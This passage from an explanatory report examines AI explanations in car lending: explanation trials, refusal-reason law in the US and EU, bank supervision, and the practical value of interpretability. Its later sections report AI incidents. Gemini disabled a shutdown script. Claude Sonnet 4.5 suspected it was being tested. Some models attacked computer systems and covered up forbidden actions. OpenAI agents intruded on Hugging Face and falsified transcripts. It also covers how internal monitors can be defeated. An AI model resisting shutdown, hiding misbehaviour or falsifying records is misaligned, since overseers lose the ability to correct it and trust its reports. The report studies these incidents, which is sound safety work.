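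The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, and the explanations always came in the second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that a separate 2024 experiment with dermatologists, by a team that also included Chanda, found no gain from adding explanations to the AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which explanations did make clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also cites cases of over-reliance, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time, as loan officers with a queue of applications would often be.

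### When checking is cheap

The best account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted path. Following a highlighted path is much easier than searching a large maze, and people can easily see if the path runs through a wall.

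Vasconcelos and colleagues found that an explanation reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the explanation. The benefit shrank when the explanation was harder to follow, and paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this view, over-reliance is often a reasonable response to an explanation that takes too long to check.

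The loan officer faces the same choice. Suppose one in 20 of the agent's recommendations is wrong, and catching an error saves the officer 30 minutes of later work. A check that caught every error would save an average of 1.5 minutes per application. An officer who considers only their own time will therefore not spend 20 minutes reading all forty pages, but will spend one minute checking the exact line that matters if the memo links to it.

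*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies a similar account to earlier research. It lists 29 results from experiments on AI-assisted decisions and asks whether people with explained advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer. In the other 24 cases, where it did not, they failed to outperform both in 21, including one on lending that used input attribution. They outperformed both in the remaining three, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

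The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and they may have decided borderline cases in their theory's favour. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took. Unlike a loan decision, though, a maze has a right answer that anyone can see. Fok and Weld give the example of two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults. No explanation could have let a loan officer verify both predictions.

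The officer can check only the facts and the reasoning behind a prediction. A Shapley value of 0.225 for debt helps with neither, because it describes how the model arrived at its score. A link to the March pay slip helps with one fact, but it can also give false reassurance. Suppose the employer's letter, on page 31, explains that the March wages arrived in April, but the memo links to the pay slip instead. The officer easily confirms that the wages are missing and signs the refusal without seeing the explanation.

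Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. If the agent had reacted to the pharmacy payments but cited the pay slip, the officer could still use the citation to catch an error about wages. Their argument holds for the officer, who only wants to know whether the recommendation is sound. But the applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan, and an unfaithful explanation is no use for that, however easy it is to check. A trial that shows officers making better decisions therefore does not show whether the lender's refusal letters give the real reasons.

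### What designers do not yet know

The trials suggest that explaining AI still takes more than ordinary product design, because good presentation doesn't make explanations work reliably and designers don't yet know basic things, such as which explanation suits which task and whom it will harm. Their usual research methods may not answer these questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes people think for themselves, for example by making them wait before it shows the AI's explanation. This reduced over-reliance, but it also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a team that asked users which version they preferred would have picked the wrong one.

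Sometimes the best design may include no explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a set of experiments from April 2026, the AI's prediction accounted for most of the gain on visual reasoning tasks. Of the formats added to it, a plain probability had the highest average accuracy, but none did significantly better than the others. *Beyond AI advice* tests an arrangement in which a person and the AI decide separately, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. In data from earlier experiments with 1,423 people, this was more accurate than 11 of 16 versions of explained advice, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. The lender could try this by having officers decide before they open the agent's memo, though it would have to pay a second officer to settle disagreements.

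Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to say what task an explanation is for, then test it on that task with the people who will use it. They accept that simple measures, such as an explanation's length, could replace some of these expensive trials, but only after researchers have shown that the measure predicts better decisions. They criticize methods meant to help users and exempt work on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding. They consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as in deep learning, and reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, whereas explanation researchers have no comparably clear sign of progress.

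A lender could test whether the explanations in its own product help. It could take old applications whose correct handling it knows, plant errors in some of the agent's memos, and randomly give officers the recommendation alone, the full memo, or a short memo with links to the relevant lines. It would count the errors officers caught, the correct recommendations they wrongly overturned, and the minutes they spent. Applicants would need a separate trial, because they have no recommendation to accept or reject. The lender could send refused applicants different versions of the letter and see which group found more mistakes in their records or had more success when they applied again.

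## Whether present tools can meet legal duties to explain

The law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In the United States, this duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the EU, it comes from data-protection law, and the AI Act adds further duties. These laws restrict what a lender may give as a reason, though none requires it to describe what happens inside a neural network. Some explanation tools produce reasons that break these restrictions.

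### The actual reasons for a refusal

A US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, its statement of reasons must be specific and give the main ones. Under the rule, as quoted on BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The car-loan lender therefore can't just write that the applicant's risk was 0.60 and the cut-off 0.20, though both figures are correct.

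The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring model may name only factors the model scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. The lender must give the real factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car.

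This seems to settle one argument among attribution specialists, at least for refusal letters. If a lender based its letter on the version of SHAP that split the attribution for a missed payment between the lender's record and the bureau's, the letter would cite a record the model had not used. It would also point the applicant to the wrong source, which matters because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from outside their own files and the application.

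The rules are looser about how to rank the factors. Both methods described in the commentary compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score for that factor. The lender's old regression and an additive model have a separate score for each factor, but the tree model does not, because its output can depend on debt and income in combination. Shapley values assign each factor a score by using a convention to divide up these combined effects. The commentary accepts other methods if they give "substantially similar" results, but when neither of the two standard methods fits the model, it is hard to say what the results should be similar to.

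For the document-reading agent, the first difficulty is deciding which rule applies. The commentary distinguishes credit scoring from "judgmental" systems, in which the reasons must relate to factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. If the loan officer reads the pay slips and independently concludes that the income is too irregular, that is a true reason for the refusal, even if the agent recommended refusal for a different reason. But if the officer signs a memo every minute, the officer has reviewed little of the evidence behind the memos. It would then be more realistic to say that the agent made the decision, and the lender would have to find out what the agent considered.

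A lender can't avoid this problem by running both systems and explaining only the easier one. Suppose the scoring model puts an applicant's risk at 0.15, below the cut-off, but the agent then recommends refusal and the officer agrees. The lender can't use the scoring model's Shapley values for the letter, because the commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the score had fallen in a middle range that required further review, the reasons would have to come from both parts. The lender also can't call the application incomplete if it had enough information to decide.

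### Guidance that no longer stands

The CFPB used to apply these rules explicitly to AI. In 2022 it issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In a second circular, on sample letters, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that they could not rely on its checklist of reasons if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused someone. It also objected to broad or vague reasons that obscure the real ones.

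The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". The bureau planned to continue its review, but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

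Withdrawing the circulars did not amend Regulation B. The requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors is still in the commentary, and the warning against ticking the nearest available box is still in the appendix with the sample letters. The withdrawal did remove a plain official statement of how these rules apply to AI, which lenders could consult and applicants could easily cite. NCLC (2025), a US centre for consumer law, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lawyer for the car-loan applicant could make much the same argument from the commentary alone.

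### A refused phone contract in Austria

In the leading European case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

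An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved in the automated decision, as Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. A second court had to enforce the judgment and asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

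The second court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used, and the company must provide it however complex the system is. For profiling of this kind, the judges said it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

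That is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and the car lender can provide one for its tree model. The letter could name debt and income as the data used, then give the two changes that would have led to approval. A printout of several hundred trees would describe the model more fully but would be a worse explanation by the court's standard.

The ruling also addressed the contradiction between the favourable score and the refusal. If the profiling that led to the refusal differed from the "equal weighting" the agency had described, the agency had to explain how it reached the actual result. It also could not withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. A company that considers information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access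 in such cases, and the judges held that EU law did not allow this.

But the judges did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a separate right to the information she would need to check the explanation herself. CK had a clue that something was wrong, but an applicant whose letter gives irregular income as the reason for refusal may have no reason to suspect that pharmacy payments led to it.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to the agent, because this part of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a loan officer signs the agent's refusals. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A routine signature may therefore not be enough to avoid the duty to explain.

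If the duty applies, the lender's decision record shows which documents the agent opened, but not which facts in them mattered. The lender could find out more by running the application again with altered documents. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 |
| March wages added | 18 |
| Pharmacy payments removed | 2 |

The lender now knows roughly how different data would have changed the result, without having looked inside the model. It also knows that a letter about irregular income would mislead the applicant. If it had changed only the wages, it would have learned that they made little difference, but not which data mattered more. The lender may also have a more serious problem, because the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on health data, and pharmacy payments could well reveal something about the applicant's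 health. A lender may therefore be reluctant to run the test.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with a few exceptions such as fraud detection. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's limitations. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the company that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

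The high-risk duties were due to apply to lenders from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for systems of this kind, including credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. The postponed duties include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, among the remedies, so the delay may not cover it.

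For the scoring model, present tools seem enough to comply with both articles. A provider could give loan officers a chart of Shapley values, a note on the baseline, and a warning that the values do not show what an applicant should change. An applicant who asked for an explanation could receive the same facts and counterfactuals as under the GDPR.

Article 86 may matter more for the agent, because it covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output as well as fully automated ones. The decision record explains the system's role well, because it shows that the agent read the documents and recommended refusal, and that an officer approved the recommendation at 11:47. The main elements of the decision are harder to establish. If the lender copies them from the memo, it relies on the model's stated reasoning, and experiments have repeatedly shown that such reasoning can leave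 out what changed a model's answer. A lender that builds its own agent may also count as the agent's provider, and would then have to meet Article 13 itself.

### What bank supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors care about explanations for a different reason. They want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid losing money or breaking the law. Since April 2026, the main text on this has been the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It replaced 2011 guidance that many banks had built their controls around. The new guidance applies mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

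If the car lender is a large bank, the guidance covers its scoring model. The bank should have independent experts challenge the model, compare its predictions with what borrowers later did, and keep monitoring it. Validators can judge whether the design is sound by examining the theory behind it. For some models, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. SHAP could be one piece of evidence among several, for instance by exposing a leaked variable. The bank should also validate a model it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

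A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank so has guidance for the model it can explain fairly well, but must largely decide for itself which controls suit the agent. When the agencies issued the guidance, the OCC, which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

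In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that does cover agents. It lists credit decisions among the uses of "Super Intelligence", the term that replaces "artificial intelligence" in OCC documents following an executive order (OCC, 2026). Examiners may look at the consequences of a failure more than at how sophisticated the system is. The OCC notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The lending agent only drafts memos, but applicants can be refused a loan because of them.

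NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group Better Markets' claim that the OCC's framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The framework does not relax the duty to give reasons. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that banks' legal obligations remain the same, that opacity may make outcomes harder to explain, and that the framework sets no new expectations for banks. An examiner who doubts the reasons in an agent's memo would therefore have to rely on Regulation B.

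### A usable account or a true one

There is a good case that the law asks only for an account people can use. The CFPB accepts short labels as reasons. The EU judges rejected the formula in favour of a concise explanation because they wanted people to be able to contest decisions. The reasons also depend partly on convention, since the CFPB accepts more than one comparison group and the choice can change which factor comes first. If all the resulting letters are lawful, the law can't require a single true ranking of causes inside the model. On this reading, a lender meets its duty by choosing a recognised method, applying it consistently and writing clearly, which requires designers and compliance staff but not interpretability researchers.

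However, the CFPB requires an explanation to give the factors "actually considered or scored", and the EU court requires it to describe the procedure "actually applied". An explanation that may misdescribe the model can't reliably meet either standard, however helpful it seems. It can also defeat the purpose of the duty, because a wrong reason doesn't help an applicant contest the decision.

The second reading fits the texts better, if it isn't taken too strictly. The rules let a lender choose how to rank and word its reasons, but they don't let it name a factor that played no part. They require accuracy about which facts counted, not about how the model combined them. Dario Amodei's remark that lenders can't legally use opaque models to assess mortgages is therefore too broad. A lender may use an opaque model if it can establish the real reasons for each refusal by other means.

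With the tree model, the lender can do this now if it checks its counterfactuals and chooses a version of SHAP that credits only variables the model uses. With the agent, the memo alone is not enough. Rerunning the agent on altered documents would give the lender some evidence for its reasons, but only about the facts it thought to alter, and the lender would have to pay for these runs on every refused application. It might be more practical to let the agent gather and summarise documents, and leave refusals to the scoring model or to an officer who reads the file before seeing any recommendation.

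## Whether knowledge of internals has proved useful in practice

If the lender can meet most of its legal duties by rerunning its agent on altered documents, it may wonder what it would gain from research into the model's internals. This research has grown quickly but has changed little about how companies build, check or explain their models, as some of the researchers themselves now complain.

### A complaint from inside the field

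Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge their work by what it allows people to do. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability itself. They rate such findings on concreteness, which is how exactly the researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how much evidence they have that it works.

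The statement "This could inform lending audits" would score low on both concreteness and validation. Suppose researchers recommended that the lender suppress a particular internal feature and supplied the code, but nobody had tried it on a refused application. The recommendation would be concrete but unvalidated. To score high on both, the researchers would also have to show that suppressing the feature prevented mistaken refusals of seasonal workers without changing other decisions.

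Orgad and colleagues admit that their examples of success are a small fraction of the literature. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. They also cite a citation analysis, which found that other researchers mostly credit interpretability papers for ideas and seldom for changing how they train, design or evaluate a model.

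They largely blame incentives. Researchers can publish a paper for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a working application as "merely engineering". Many studies also use small models and simplified tasks. Researchers tend to compare a new method with other interpretability methods, but a company would want to know whether it works better than rewriting the prompt.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) as ways to steer language models. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often worked better. This fits Guide Labs' experience with Steerling-8B, where asking for a concept in the prompt worked about as well as injecting it. AxBench also tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text, and simple methods that read a model's internal activity did best.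 Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks.

The steering result weakens the case for interpretability as a way to control a model, but it matters less for explanation. A lender that wants its agent to ignore a branch manager's opinion of seasonal workers should try an instruction first. But a better prompt won't help it find out whether that opinion affected last month's refusals.

Orgad and colleagues list a mixed group of successes. In one, researchers estimated which training demonstrations were making a robot worse, and got state-of-the-art results using a third of the original data. This method identifies influential training examples without showing what the network computes, so it counts as interpretability only under a broad definition. In another, researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn. The example closest to lending comes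 from medicine, where patching may reveal that a model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details.

### DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then reported disappointing results in 2025 and cut back the work. A classifier built from a few readable features generally did no better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training examples, though the team had expected it to. The autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge, known as unlearning.

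In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) think they went wrong in measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what error would be small enough for any practical purpose. They still value autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, but they now think researchers who know what they are looking for should collect examples and study those directly. A lender that suspects the pharmacy payments would do better with labelled applications and a probe than with a list of several million features.

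The team has also stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works. It now picks problems where it can measure success and first tries methods that take little effort, including some that don't involve examining the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. In what looked like self-preservation, Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after it was explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

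The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then complied every time. They did not go on to study the model's internals, because doing so is expensive for such a large model and was no longer necessary. One of the best-known interpretability teams had settled a question about a model's apparent motives by reading text and editing a prompt, which any competent product team could have done.

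Some researchers in the field dislike this approach. One reply to the post argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and imagines asking Newton or Darwin for a plan showing how their work would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study internals face disadvantages that their competitors avoid. The work that survives is then the work that beat the simpler method, which may not be the work that taught people most about the model. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

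I would not expect a lender to care about this argument.

 It has no reason to pay for the more expensive method unless that method finds something the cheaper one misses.

### Reading a model before its release

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's safety audits, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the models it audits. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, drawing on the system card, the report that Anthropic publishes with a model. The auditors ran 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and it misbehaved in none of them. But in more than 80 per cent it said that it suspected a test, so it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests.

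To find out, the researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent this suspicion. Some were the difference between its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from those directions and ran the scenarios again. The model voiced its suspicion less often, and with some directions it misbehaved again, in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the changes did not come merely from disturbing the network.

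Nanda and colleagues describe this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation, and put the true rate at roughly 8 per cent. That account is a little generous. Henry notes that most settings produced rates between 0 and 5 per cent, and none exceeded the previous model's rate of about 11 per cent. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even so, the auditors learned that they couldn't take the zero at face value, and they could not have worked out how to check it from the scenarios alone.

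They did it without knowing how the model recognises a test. A crude direction was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. A lender could face the same problem if it tested its agent for discrimination using pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If the applications looked artificial, the agent might treat them more carefully than real ones.

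Sonnet 4.5 wrote down its suspicions that it was being tested. For models that don't, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns internal activity into sentences. One copy of the language model describes the activity in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activity close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used the tool to find cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so.

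For the lending agent, such a tool might produce "the applicant's income looks unstable" as the model processes the March pay slip, or mention illness as it processes the pharmacy payments. An auditor would find that much easier to use than a diagram of features. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the model's activity, without testing whether the sentences are true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the describing model can invent things, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which phrase. The lender would be using one model's text to check another's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods, and a lender would need to do the same before changing a refusal letter.

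They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the right answer was known. AI agents that investigated the model with the tool outperformed those that used the baseline methods, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic had run a similar exercise with people in 2025, and three of four teams discovered a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data. These exercises are among the fairest tests the field has, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

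### Monitors for ordinary products

Commercial uses are fewer, and most of the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Goodfire worked with the Japanese online retailer Rakuten on detecting personal information in messages to its AI services. Goodfire reports that probes on a model's internal activity did much better than having a language model of the same size read and judge each message, and cost far less than having a larger model do so. Goodfire also hopes to shape what models learn during training, and in 2026 it reported using probes to reward a small Google model for avoiding false statements. By its count, the retrained model was 58 per cent less likely to make them than the original.

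Both products are useful if the figures hold up for other customers, but neither explains a decision. A probe can flag a sentence in the agent's memo as probably false, but it cannot show why the agent recommended refusal.

Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The interview is evidence that a large bank is interested in the method, but not that the method works. To show that it works, somebody would have to compare it with reading the same system's inputs, outputs and logs.

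Such a comparison should count how many cases the monitor catches that other checks miss, as well as how many it catches in total. Suppose the lending agent writes 10,000 memos a year and 100 of them give a false reason. Staff who review the records catch 60 of these, and a probe catches 30. If all 30 are among the 60, the probe has added nothing. If the probe is as likely to catch a memo that staff missed as one they caught, it catches 30 per cent of the 40 they missed, which is 12 more. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 sound memos. Staff would have to look through 129 warnings, 99 of them false, to find those 12.

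Nanda makes this kind of case for monitoring internals, arguing in a passage Henry quotes that a method adds value if it has some signal and makes different mistakes from other methods, even if it misses a lot. Whether catching 12 more false reasons is worth 129 reviews depends on how much a false reason harms the applicant and the lender.

### The 2027 target

Amodei set a much higher standard in 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. It is hard to say what would count as success, because nobody has a list of the faults that arise in a model by themselves. If researchers plant 20 faults and find 15, they have found most of the planted ones, but they still don't know what share of the other faults they have found.

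Reliable detection is harder still, because an auditor who finds no feature for deception at work may have looked in the wrong place. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Monitors can also fail when someone tries to defeat them. Henry's earlier post cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

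By Anthropic's own account in December 2026, the need for interpretability has grown faster than its reliability. Lindsey writes that the company now uses interpretability to investigate real incidents, including cases where its models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Meanwhile, reading what models write is becoming a weaker safeguard. According to its system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

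Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of Lindsey's update, adds that Anthropic does not yet consider monitoring of internal activity reliable enough to be a main line of defence. It can already help to catch problems that other monitoring might miss. This is real progress since 2025, but it is still far from reliably detecting most problems. If Amodei meant the start of 2027, Anthropic will almost certainly miss the target, and meeting it by the end of that year looks doubtful.

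Researchers elsewhere are no more hopeful about the larger goal of understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to it.

One of the most serious failures of 2026 also shows how far practice lags behind. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the internals of the main model. METR could not even query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

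### Who can look inside

The car lender is in a weaker position than those investigators. It rents its agent's model from a supplier, and can only send documents and get text back. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, so the lender could not run even a perfect method for tracing a refusal to its cause. Researchers often justify interpretability work by the risks of the most powerful models, but many of those models are closed to outsiders.

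The supplier could run it for the lender, but would need the applicant's forty pages and the exact version of the model that processed them. The supplier would also be reporting on its own product. Orgad and colleagues consider verifying that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public. A supplier's assurance that its model never uses health information would be even harder to check.

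Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and examining that instead, as a partial substitute. This might alert the lender to a suspicious document, but it can't explain a refusal, because the smaller model may be influenced by the pharmacy payments even if the agent's model wasn't.

The lender's remaining option is to run the agent on an open-weight model. It could then record the model's activity on every application, suppress features and patch in the missing wages. It would need people who know the model's internals and the specialised software, and a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. A large bank might manage that, but a small car lender would probably choose a smaller model and would have to test whether it read bank statements as accurately as the model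 it replaced.
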